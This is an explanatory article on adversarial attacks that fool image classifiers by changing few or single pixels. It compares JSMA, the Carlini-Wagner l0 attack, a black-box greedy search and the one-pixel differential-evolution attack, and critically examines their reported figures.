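Papernot and colleagues also recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the digits. These readers correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with 14.29% or more changed. The researchers put everything from 14.29% to 100% into one group, so the 71% is an average over digits with very different amounts of damage and doesn't show that legibility drops suddenly at 14.29%.

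### Where the hundred pixels come from

The attack changed an average of 32 pixels, far fewer than "about a hundred", which fits the hardest cases and the limit the researchers set on it.

In a demonstration with one digit from each class, Papernot and colleagues tried all nine wrong labels without limiting the number of rounds. The attack changed between 2 and 108 pixels (0.26% to 13.78% of the picture), with an average of 32. For the main experiment, they set the limit Υ to 14.5%, which allows ⌊784 × 14.5 / 200⌋ = 56 rounds and therefore at most 112 changed pixels (14.29%). They chose this limit because a higher one hardly improved the success rate.

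*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by several of the same researchers, sets the limit at 112 changes because people or automatic checks could detect more than that. Carlini and Wagner (2016) repeat 112 as the threshold for detection in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The hundred-pixel figure therefore began as a limit imposed on the attack, not as a measurement of how many pixels an attack typically needs.

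The appeal to human perception is also weak because of how the reading test grouped its digits. The test used only handwritten digits, yet the distillation researchers kept the same limit of 112 changes for CIFAR-10, where it affects 3.6% of the colour values instead of 14.3% of the pixels in a digit image.

They also recorded how many changes JSMA needed to reach the easiest of the nine wrong labels for each test picture. On networks without a defence, the average was 1.55% of the pixels on MNIST and 0.39% of the colour values on CIFAR-10, which is about 12 changes in both cases. So in 2015, the same attack that produced the figure of a hundred needed only about a dozen changes if the attacker didn't care which wrong label came out.

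The same experiments tested a proposed defence, defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier network instead of on plain labels. In its strongest version, it cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, and the average number of pixels changed for the easiest label rose from 12 to about 110. Because the limit was 112 pixels and almost no attacks succeeded, the higher average mostly reflects attacks that reached the limit without succeeding.

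Carlini and Wagner showed that the cause was numerical. Distillation had raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, softmax gives almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for all the others, and the derivatives shrink until the computer rounds them to zero. JSMA then cannot rank the pixels. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before applying softmax, which restored the derivatives. The attack then succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had added no protection against it. They also found that choosing one pixel at a time worked as well as choosing pairs, as one would expect once the derivatives come from probabilities.

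Using the logits directly avoids the rounding problem, but β adds up the changes for all the other classes, including those with no chance of being predicted. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. The saliency rule would reject the pixel because the other classes gain overall, even if the least likely class would still be far behind. JSMA can therefore miss useful pixels on ordinary networks as well as distilled ones.

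### Starting with every pixel and removing them

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that instead starts with a perturbation that may change every pixel, then removes the least useful pixels one by one.

Because the pixel count gives the search no gradient to follow, the attack repeatedly solves an easier problem with ℓ2 as the measure of size. For a perturbation δ, it minimises

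*‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),*

where f is the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the target, or zero once the target is ahead. As in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the constant c balances a small change against a successful one. To keep the pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as a function that can only produce numbers between 0 and 1, and then adjust the input to that function. The full attack has five steps:

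1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the ℓ2 attack on the allowed pixels until it finds a perturbation that produces the target label.
3. Multiply the change in each allowed pixel by the gradient of f at the altered picture. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the error.
4. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freeze it there and go back to step 2.
5. When the ℓ2 attack fails, keep the last perturbation that worked.

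The attack needs the gradient in step 3 because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the label much. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels.

In step 2, they begin with c at about 0.0001, double it after every failure, and give up only when c passes a very high limit, such as ten billion. They also start each search from the previous solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the best perturbation only slightly. Without this shortcut, the attack would have to solve hundreds of problems from scratch for each MNIST digit. Even with the shortcut, their attacks were 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA.

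### The two attacks on the same networks

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack and JSMA on the first 1,000 test pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested two versions of JSMA, one that takes its derivatives from the logits and one from the softmax probabilities. This table gives the average number of changes for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest.

| Pictures and target | ℓ0 attack | JSMA with logits | JSMA with probabilities |
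|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on every picture, except that JSMA with logits reached only 98% of the hardest targets on MNIST. The averages therefore leave out few failures.

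With a random target, the ℓ0 attack needed about a dozen changes (13 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST). It needed fewer for the easiest target and two or three dozen for the hardest. JSMA needed about a hundred for the hardest target on MNIST, or for a random target on CIFAR-10 when it used probabilities. The drop from a hundred to a dozen therefore partly reflects a change of target. With the same target and network, the ℓ0 attack needed between a tenth and half as many changes as JSMA.

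Carlini and Wagner's figures for JSMA with a random target on MNIST, 45 and 56 pixels, are higher than the average of 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported. The two groups used different networks and treated hard cases differently. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however many pixels it took, while Papernot and colleagues stopped at 112 and left the failures out of their average. The choice of targets doesn't explain the gap, because an average over all nine targets should be about the same as the average for a random one.

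The CIFAR-10 network classified only about 80% of the pictures correctly. If the average of 5.9 for the easiest label includes the misclassified pictures as zeros, the average for the rest is about 7.4. The CIFAR-10 figures may also be counts of colour values rather than whole pixels.

Carlini and Wagner also ran the ℓ0 attack on distilled networks. For the easiest label on MNIST, it always succeeded and changed 10 pixels on average. Against a weaker attack, defensive distillation had seemed to raise this average from 12 to 110.

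On ImageNet, the ℓ0 attack needed more than a dozen pixels for most targets. Against Inception v3, whose input has 89,401 pixels, it changed an average of 48 pixels (0.05%) to cause any error, 410 (0.5%) to reach a random label and 5,200 (5.8%) to reach the least likely label. The choice of target mattered much more than it did on the small pictures. Reaching the least likely label took more than a hundred times as many changes as causing any error, whereas the hardest target on MNIST took about four times as many as the easiest. One plausible reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a photograph usually has some wrong label that is closely related to the correct one and many others that are very different from it.

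Carlini and Wagner list JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture because it would take too long to run. With three colour values per pixel, it would have to compare about 36 billion pairs of values in every round. They could have made it consider single values instead, but its success rate then fell sharply.

### Why adding and removing pixels give different counts

JSMA adds pixels to a set and never removes them. A pixel that looked useful in the first round may turn out to be unnecessary after twenty others have changed, but it stays white and still counts toward the total. JSMA's rankings also contain errors because gradients are less accurate for large pixel changes.

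The derivative also doesn't account for how much a pixel's value can still change. For a linear classifier, the exact method ranks pixels by their weight times the available change, while JSMA ranks them by weight alone. This makes little difference on MNIST, where most pixels are black and can change by the full range. In colour photographs, many values are near the middle or the top of the range, which may be one reason JSMA falls further behind on CIFAR-10.

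JSMA is also restricted to either brightening all the pixels it changes or darkening all of them. Wiyatno and Xu's variant, Maximal JSMA, considers both directions and every possible label in each round. In one set of tests on MNIST, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the brightening attack aimed at the easiest label. On CIFAR-10, however, it made 19.1 changes instead of 15.5. Having more options in each round doesn't guarantee a smaller total, because the change that looks best in one round may not belong to the smallest set of changes that works. The ordinary attack also had an advantage, because Wiyatno and Xu ran it separately for all nine wrong labels and kept only the best result.

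The ℓ0 attack starts from a perturbation that already fools the classifier, so it measures each pixel's contribution to a complete solution. After each removal, it readjusts all the remaining pixels. This helps with pixels that matter only in combination, like the two black pixels in the earlier example, which had no effect until both turned white. In a real network, a unit that responds only to such a combination usually depends on many pixels, and changing them all slightly can activate it before the attack discards any.

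Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues had started from an all-black picture and tried to make the network classify it as each digit in turn. JSMA had produced a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the pictures produced by the ℓ0 attack looked like digits. Evidently the network could be fooled with fewer white pixels than JSMA had added, and too few for a person to see a digit.

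Removing pixels can also go wrong, because a frozen pixel never becomes available again. While many pixels are free, the ℓ2 attack moves each of them only a little, so the early rankings favour pixels that are useful for small changes. In the earlier linear example, one pixel has weight 3 and can move by only 0.1, and the other has weight 1 and can move by 1. An early solution might move them by 0.03 and 0.01, lowering the margin by 0.09 and 0.01. The attack would then discard the pixel with weight 1 first, although that pixel could lower the margin further than the other.

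The ℓ0 attack can also stop too early. It removes a pixel and ends if the ℓ2 search then fails, but removing a different pixel might have worked, or a better search might have found a solution with the pixels that were left. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", so their counts, like JSMA's, are only upper bounds.

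## Choosing pixels by querying the network

An attacker without the gradients that JSMA and the ℓ0 attack rely on can still change a pixel, submit the image and check the network's output. Nina Narodytska and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan took this approach in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* in December 2016. They asked whether changing one pixel could fool a network, and how large that change would have to be.

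*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) is a later and better-known paper on the same question. It used an evolutionary algorithm to find the pixel. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) dates the attack to this work, in October 2017. The 2016 work does have some quantitative results, although the most striking of them come from pictures that could not exist. Su and colleagues say it has none, but name it as the only earlier work to mention changing a label with one pixel.

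### Critical pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone can make the network misclassify the picture. A critical set is a group of pixels that can do the same when changed together. The minimum pixel count for a picture is therefore the size of its smallest critical set.

Checking one pixel thoroughly would mean trying all 16.7 million colours it could take. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried one colour per pixel, using this rule for each of its three values:

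*new value = p · sign(old value).*

The rule makes sense because networks usually receive normalised pictures. Normalising subtracts an average from every value and rescales the result, so dark values become negative and bright ones positive, typically between about −2 and 2. The rule changes a pixel with the values 0.7, −0.2 and −1.1 to 1, −1 and −1 if p = 1, and to 100, −100 and −100 if p = 100.

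For each collection, the researchers drew 1,000 test pictures and kept those that the network labelled correctly. They picked a pixel at random, applied the rule and sent the altered picture to the network. They repeated this for half as many trials as the picture had pixels (512 on CIFAR-10), restoring the pixel after each trial. The share of trials that caused an error estimates the share of critical pixels at that value of p. This test needs only the network's label, not its scores.

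Random picks work well when critical pixels are common. If 1% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are critical, 512 random picks miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If only one pixel is critical, they miss it about 61% of the time.

With p = 1, changing one pixel caused an automobile to be classified as a truck and, in another image, a cat to be classified as a dog. More pixels were critical at larger values of p, and at p = 100 almost 80% of the randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pixels were critical. The share was lower on MNIST, where most pixels belong to the background. It was also lower on STL-10, which contains 96-by-96 colour images, probably because each pixel makes up less of the image.

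For ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed random sets of 50 pixels instead of single pixels. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 picture (the paper gives 0.09%). There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ such sets, so they sampled up to 5,000 per picture. They used larger values of p than before, and critical sets again became more common as p increased.

### Values that no picture can contain

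The high share of critical pixels at p = 100 may reflect the missing limit on pixel values more than the network itself. The 80% figure does not mean that four in five pixels of an ordinary picture can fool a network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that their rule can produce values outside the valid range, and if that range ends at 2, a value of 100 is fifty times the maximum. In the earlier linear example, an attacker had to turn 200 grey pixels black or white to bring the margin to zero. Without a limit on the values, the attacker could do the same by moving any one of the 1,024 pixels by 100 times the full range.

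Valid colours are much less effective. If almost 80% of pixels are critical on average, at least that share of the pictures must contain one. Su and colleagues changed 100 randomly chosen pixels in each picture, one at a time, to random colours, and fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on only 50%, 42% and 16% of the pictures. They used other networks, a noisier version of CIFAR-10 and fewer trials, so the comparison is rough.

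Croce and Hein came closer to a direct check. They could not get the code or networks from the 2016 work, so they retrained one of its architectures. They set every pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. The median picture still needed two changed pixels, so at most about half of the pictures had a critical pixel at those colours.

### A greedy local search

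To keep the final picture valid, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan gave up the limit of one pixel and built critical sets a few pixels at a time:

1. Choose 10% of the pixels at random as candidates (102 on CIFAR-10, about 5,000 on ImageNet).
2. Test each candidate separately. Set it to p · sign(old value), query the network, record the probability of the correct class and undo the change.
3. Select the five candidates whose trial changes lowered that probability most.
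4. Change those five in the picture itself by multiplying their colour values by 1.5. If a result leaves the valid range, wrap it around to the other end.
5. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, take as new candidates all pixels within five rows and five columns of a pixel just changed, and return to step 2.

The search runs for at most 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it does not change that pixel again for the next 30 rounds. The pseudocode sorts the candidates in the wrong direction for step 3, but the text makes the intended order clear.

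Wrapping can change a value a great deal. If the range runs from −2 to 2, a value of 1.6 that grows to 2.4 comes back as −1.6, so a bright value becomes a dark one. A value of 0.2 rises only to 0.3 and does not wrap. The 2017 version of *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, argues that wrapping keeps values closer to the originals "in absolute sense" than cutting them off at the limit. That can only refer to their size without the sign, because here wrapping moves the value by 3.2 and cutting it off would move it by 0.4. The larger jump probably helps an attacker who wants to change few pixels.

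In step 2, the researchers raise p when the trials leave the correct class with a probability near 1 and lower it when that probability drops below about 0.3. Because p has no upper limit, this step still allows impossible values, so the researchers assume that the attacker can feed arbitrary numbers to the network. An attacker could not send some of these trial pictures to an online service that accepts only image files.

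They describe the trials as an implicit approximation of the gradient. A large trial change can also reveal effects that the gradient misses, but the search then applies a different change to the picture, so it may select a pixel for an effect that the final change does not have. Foolbox's *Score-based attacks*, which documents a software library's version of the method, gives p a default of 10, so a value of 0.2 becomes 10 in the trial but 0.3 in the final picture.

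Searching next to the pixels just changed saves queries if sensitive pixels lie close together. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) later provided evidence that they do. A successful one-pixel change tended to still work when moved to a neighbouring pixel, but rarely did when moved to a random position.

Testing each candidate takes one query. Changing 33 pixels on CIFAR-10 takes about seven rounds, and each round after the first can have up to 605 candidates, so the total could reach roughly 3,500 queries. The 2017 version treats the number of changed pixels as a bound on the average number of queries, which cannot be right because the first round alone takes 102 queries. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a newer attack that also works pixel by pixel, uses a substitute network to decide which pixels to try first.

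### How many pixels the search changed

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported each network's error rate before and after the attack. The error rate after the attack includes pictures that the network had already misclassified, so the success rates in this table are calculated without them. The pixel counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Pictures | Error before | Error after | Success rate | Pixels changed |
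|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two networks | 0.3–0.4% | 91–93% | 91–93% | 17–18 |
| CIFAR-10, four networks | 12–20% | 98% | 97% | 31–38 |
| STL-10, four networks | 27–44% | 53–66% | 27–53% | 100–111 |
| ImageNet, three smaller VGG networks | 58–59% | 91–94% | 79–85% | 201–216 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46% | 72% | 48% | 276 |

On CIFAR-10, where the search changed about 3% to 4% of the pixels, the correction to the success rate is tiny, so Su and colleagues introduced little error when they copied the error rates into their own comparison as success rates. The correction matters much more on ImageNet, where the search changed 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels. The search failed on just over half of the pictures on which it had to fool VGG-19, even though the network's error rate was 72%.

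These counts are far above the minimum. The local search averaged 38 pixels on one architecture, and Croce and Hein later averaged 2.75 on their own retrained network with the same architecture. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack had also needed fewer changes on CIFAR-10, though it had access to the gradients and was run on a different network. Like JSMA, the local search only adds pixels, and it adds five in every round, so it cannot return a perturbation of fewer than five. It therefore could not be used to answer the question about one pixel that had prompted it.

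Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared their local search only with the fast gradient sign method and concluded that the search was more effective. That holds for some of the networks. On the two STL-10 networks trained without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, the fast gradient sign method raised the error to 87% and 91%, against 53% and 59% for the local search. The gradient method also did better on VGG-19. On several networks with batch normalisation, however, it produced no adversarial examples. A numerical problem with the gradients might have caused this, as it did with defensive distillation, which would make the gradient method look weaker than it was.

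Harder goals required changing more pixels. The search changed an average of 74 pixels to push the correct class out of a CIFAR-10 network's top four guesses, raising the share of pictures with that error from 2% to 60%. In the 2017 version's targeted attacks, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan raised the probability of a chosen class instead of lowering that of the correct one. Success rates ranged from 21% when the target was "frog" to 72% when it was "bird".

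### Saliency and adversarial training

If the trials approximate the gradient, the search should choose pixels where the gradient is steep. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan checked this on ImageNet by ranking each picture's pixels by how steeply the correct class's probability changed with each one. The top 10% of the ranking contained 23% of the pixels the search had chosen, a modest overlap but more than the 10% expected by chance.

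They also calculated that such an overlap would be very unlikely by chance with about 200 pixels. The calculation assumes that the pixels are chosen independently, but the search deliberately picks neighbours, and pixels with steep gradients may also cluster. If the search happened to start in a sensitive area, it could pick many high-ranking pixels there, so the overlap is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

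Adversarial training on examples from the search made networks only 1 to 2 percentage points better on average at resisting new attacks. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attributed this to the training pictures, which had a few strongly altered pixels and so did not resemble ordinary data. Croce and Hein got much better results by training with a different few-pixel attack. When they allowed ten changed pixels on CIFAR-10, their strongest attack left an ordinary network with 2.2% robust accuracy and the specially trained one with 46%. The weak 2016 result therefore probably had more to do with the training method than with few-pixel changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also suggested monitoring queries, because the search has to send the network hundreds of nearly identical pictures before it finds one that works.

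## The one-pixel attack

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried one colour at each pixel they tested, then moved on to larger sets of pixels. In October 2017, Su and colleagues at Kyushu University in Japan limited the change to one pixel and searched for the best position and colour together. Their attacker needs the probability that the network assigns to each class, but not the network's parameters or gradients.

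An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, each of which can take 16.7 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues show geometrically how narrow this search is. A grey image with only three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, and changing one pixel moves the point along one of three perpendicular lines. Changing two pixels moves it within one of three planes. An attack with an ℓ2 limit can move the point in any direction, but only a short way. A one-pixel attack can move it only along one of the three lines, but as far as the valid range allows.

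### How differential evolution chooses the pixel

To search these changes, Su and colleagues used differential evolution, an optimisation method that Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population, and makes new candidates by combining old ones. Here, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column x, its row y, and its new red, green and blue values. An attack on five pixels uses 25 numbers. The search works as follows:

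1. Create 400 candidates. Draw x and y evenly from the whole picture, and each colour value from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the picture, query the network and record the candidate's fitness. In a targeted attack, this is the probability of the target label, and higher is better. In the ImageNet attack, it is the probability of the correct label, and lower is better.
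3. For each of the 400 places in the population, pick three different candidates a, b and c at random and combine them into a new candidate, called a child.
4. Query the network with each child. If the child is fitter than the candidate that holds its place, called the parent, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

The update rule in step 3 is:

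*child = a + F · (b − c), with F = 0.5.*

Here is one update with made-up numbers:

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| b | 14 | 8 | 250 | 100 | 20 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 150 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.5 · (b − c) | 4 | −2 | 50 | −50 | −30 |
| Child | 14 | 18 | 250 | −10 | 30 |

A green value of −10 is impossible, so the program has to bring it back into range, for instance by setting it to 0. The attacker then colours the pixel at column 14, row 18 a strong red and queries the network. If the network gave the target label a probability of 4% with the parent's pixel, a child that raises it to 11% replaces the parent, while one that lowers it to 3% is discarded.

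At first the candidates are spread across the picture, so b and c differ a lot and the children land far from a. As the better candidates gather around a few promising pixels and colours, these differences shrink and the search takes smaller steps. This works only if neighbouring pixels have similar effects, which Vargas and Su later found to be common. The one-to-one contest in step 4 also keeps the population varied, because a very good child can displace only one parent. Su and colleagues left out crossover, a step in most versions of differential evolution that copies some of the parent's numbers into the child.

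A February 2018 version of Su and colleagues' paper gives the rule with b + c instead of b − c, as does *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field. With a plus sign, the child in the example would be (20, 30, 400, 190, 110), and children's numbers would average twice their parents'. Within a few generations, the coordinates would fall outside the image. The final version of Su and colleagues' paper has the minus sign, so the plus was almost certainly a misprint.

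The search can stop before 100 generations, under a rule that differed between experiments. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it stopped once the target label's probability passed 90%. In a later CIFAR-10 experiment, it stopped as soon as the target label became more probable than the original. On ImageNet, it stopped when the correct label's probability fell below 5%. These rules affect the network's measured confidence in its wrong answers.

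### What the search costs and how much it changes the pixel

A full search takes 40,400 queries, 400 for the initial population and 400 for each generation. Su and colleagues report these averages:

| Network | Queries | Average change per colour value (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv (CIFAR-10) | 16,000 | 123 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 12,400 | 133 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 20,000 | 145 |
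| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 25,600 | 158 |

That is a lot of queries for a CIFAR-10 picture. Setting each of the 1,024 pixels to each of the eight extreme colours, as Croce and Hein later did, takes only 8,192. Differential evolution can also find colours between the extremes, but this may not be worth the extra queries on such small pictures. The ImageNet pictures in this experiment have 227 by 227 pixels, so trying the eight colours everywhere would take about 412,000 queries, and a guided search is much more useful there.

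The attack changes each colour value of the chosen pixel by 123 on average, almost half the full range. This change has an ℓ2 size of at least 0.84, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

### Results on three sets of pictures

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks: AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16. AllConv consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the picture. They used two sets of test pictures, the original CIFAR-10 test set and one from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. For ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet.

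| Pictures and network | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Average probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, AllConv | 19.8% | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 23.2% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 16.5% | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| Original CIFAR-10, AllConv | 3.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Original CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 4.8% | 35.2% | 60.1% |
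| Original CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 5.6% | 31.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | not tested | 16.0% | 22.9% |

On the Kaggle pictures, the researchers ran only targeted attacks, nine for each of 500 pictures, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. An untargeted result could therefore take more than 360,000 queries. On the original pictures, they also ran untargeted attacks directly, and the success rates were close to those counted from targeted attacks (22.6% against 22.7% on AllConv, 35.2% against 32.0% on Network in Network, and 31.4% against 30.3% on VGG16). Counting this way therefore probably didn't distort the Kaggle results much.

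The targeted rate is an average over nine wrong labels, so 19.8% means that changing one pixel could give the average picture 1.8 different wrong labels. On the original pictures, the average was 0.3 to 0.5. Changing one pixel could not produce any wrong label for most of those pictures, and it could produce 1.3 to 1.7 on average for the rest.

Some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others. Attacks often turned a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. They usually worked about as often in one direction as in the other, but there were exceptions. On the original pictures, for example, ships often became airplanes but airplanes rarely became ships. The exceptions varied from network to network, and Su and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find them hard to exploit. In one rare case, changing a single pixel could make AllConv assign a picture of a dog to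 any of the other nine classes, each with a probability of nearly 100%.

The success rate on the Kaggle pictures rose with the number of pixels changed. Changing three pixels fooled AllConv on 86.5% of them, and changing five fooled Network in Network on 86.3%. The success rates for targeted attacks were 40.6% and 44.0%, respectively. The two sets of results come from different networks, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the fourth and fifth pixels.

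### How much the evolutionary search adds

The random search described earlier, with 100 attempts per picture, fooled AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle pictures, Network in Network on 41.7% and VGG16 on 15.6%. Differential evolution raised those rates by 19, 30 and 48 percentage points.

Differential evolution had an advantage over random search in this comparison because it used far more queries. Su and colleagues state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations, but this is hard to reconcile with 100 random attempts per picture or with a limit of about 40,000 queries per evolutionary search. The gap would probably have been smaller with a few thousand random attempts.

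The random results also indicate how common successful changes are. If 0.7% of all possible one-pixel changes to a picture fool the network, 100 random attempts have an even chance of finding one. About half of the Kaggle pictures had at least that share of successful changes on AllConv. On VGG16, most of the vulnerable pictures had a far smaller share, and the guided search had its largest advantage over random attempts.

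The random search also produced a higher average probability for the wrong label on AllConv, 87.7% against 79.4%. Its average leaves out the harder pictures on which it failed, so the higher figure doesn't make it the better attack.

### Why the two CIFAR-10 results differ

Success rates were two to three times as high on the Kaggle pictures as on the original ones. The contents of the Kaggle set explain much of the difference. According to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the set has 300,000 pictures, but only 10,000 count towards a competitor's score. The other 290,000 are there to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test pictures by hand. A random sample of 500 would contain about 17 of the pictures that count.

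Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures in the set, and some with a few random bad pixels. They argue that these flaws make the test more realistic, because pictures in practice often contain unknown noise. But a network may classify a blurred picture with low confidence even before the attack, in which case a smaller change is enough to fool it.

The researchers also kept pictures that the network already misclassified and treated the network's prediction as the true label. For example, if the network classifies a picture of a ship as an airplane and changing one pixel changes the prediction to "ship", the attack counts as a success, although the new prediction is correct. In the experiment on the original pictures, Su and colleagues used only pictures that the network classified correctly.

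This rule can't account for the whole gap. AllConv was 85.6% accurate, so it would have misclassified about 14.4% of the pictures before the attack. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of those, it would still have fooled the network on about 63% of the rest, compared with 22.6% on the original set. The same calculation gives about 67% for Network in Network and 56% for VGG16. Most of the gap therefore has some other cause, unless the networks were much less accurate on the altered pictures than these figures suggest.

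Su and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the clean pictures. That is plausible, but they also retrained the networks, removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from AllConv, and let the search stop earlier. VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool on the Kaggle pictures, but it was easier to fool than AllConv on the original ones.

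On the original test set, changing one pixel broke between 23% and 35% of correct classifications on these three networks. This is the better measure of how often a one-pixel change can work, but it is a lower bound because the search may have missed some successful changes.

### How the headline figure changed

In the abstract of their paper's first version, Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel fooled the network on 73.8% of the test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. They revised both numbers several times, but most people heard the original success rate of about three-quarters.

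| Version | CIFAR-10 pictures fooled | Average confidence | ImageNet pictures fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 73.8% | 98.7% | none reported in the abstract |
| Late 2017 | 70.97% | 97.47% | none reported in the surveys that cite it |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.22% of 600 |
| Final version (2019) | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% of 105 |

The last two CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the three networks. In February 2018, Su and colleagues still described the pictures only as coming from the CIFAR-10 test set. In the final abstract, they name the Kaggle set and write that the original set has "the same vulnerability", but they don't give the success rate on the original set. That rate averaged about 30%, less than half the rate on the Kaggle set.

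A similar problem affects a table that compares the attack with earlier ones. The February version listed one-pixel success rates of 73% and 64% for two CIFAR-10 networks, with the conclusion in the caption that one pixel is enough for most natural images. The final version has rates of 35.2% and 31.4%, from the original test set, but the same caption.

The stopping rule also changed, from a probability of 50% for the targeted search in the February version to 90% in the final version. Yet the success rate, confidence and number of queries for AllConv are identical in both. One of the descriptions must be wrong, so the confidence figures deserve less weight than the success rates.

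News reports in late 2017 relied on the early figures. BBC News, in *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change*, reported that the attack worked on about 74% of the test images and that changing one pixel had made a classifier label a stealth bomber a dog. Rethink Research, in *Hype-busting single pixel change enough to spoof AI image-spotters*, misread the figure as meaning that one pixel could trick three-quarters of networks, rather than three-quarters of images. It also gave success rates of 82% for three pixels and 87.3% for five.

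Gizmodo Australia made a larger mistake when it reported that the Japanese researchers had got a classifier to label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle by changing a single pixel. A different group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had created the turtle and altered its texture and colour so that the error persisted from different angles. Gizmodo later corrected its own version of the story, *MIT Researchers Trick AI Into Thinking 3D-Printed Turtle Is a Rifle*.

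Research papers also repeated the superseded numbers. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) gave the success rate as 70.97% and the confidence as 97.47% in their survey *Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning*. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gave the same figures.

### Small pictures, weak networks and low confidence

The hardware and electronics website Hackaday was unimpressed, arguing in *One Pixel Attack Fools Neural Networks* (2018) that each pixel matters a great deal in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. It added that the networks were weak, with an accuracy of around 68%, and so often had low confidence in their first choice. Switching such a network to its second choice should not be hard.

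Hackaday's accuracy figure of 68% is wrong. In the version of the paper available at the time, the CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 85% and 88%. Hackaday may have confused accuracy with the attack's average success rate, which was 68%. Its point about unsure networks was good, though, because the published results included pictures that the networks got wrong. The experiment on the original test set avoided this problem by using only correctly classified pictures, and one pixel still fooled the networks on 23% to 35% of them. Some of those pictures may have been classified correctly by a narrow margin, so the result doesn't show that one pixel can overturn a confident classification.

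Su and colleagues tested larger pictures only in the ImageNet experiment, where one pixel was 0.002% of the picture instead of 0.1%. The attack fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 105 pictures, or about 17. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 24%. AlexNet was also a weak network by then, with an accuracy of 57.3%. The researchers followed the same procedure as on the Kaggle pictures, so the 105 probably include some that AlexNet misclassified before the attack.

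The search on ImageNet was much less thorough than on CIFAR-10. For lack of time, the researchers kept the limit of 100 generations, although the pictures had 50 times as many pixels. This allowed fewer than one query per pixel, compared with 39 on CIFAR-10. A longer search would probably have fooled AlexNet more often. The drop in the success rate from 41% in the February version to 16% in the final one is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used different pictures. They note that the method of resizing or cropping the pictures can affect the rate.

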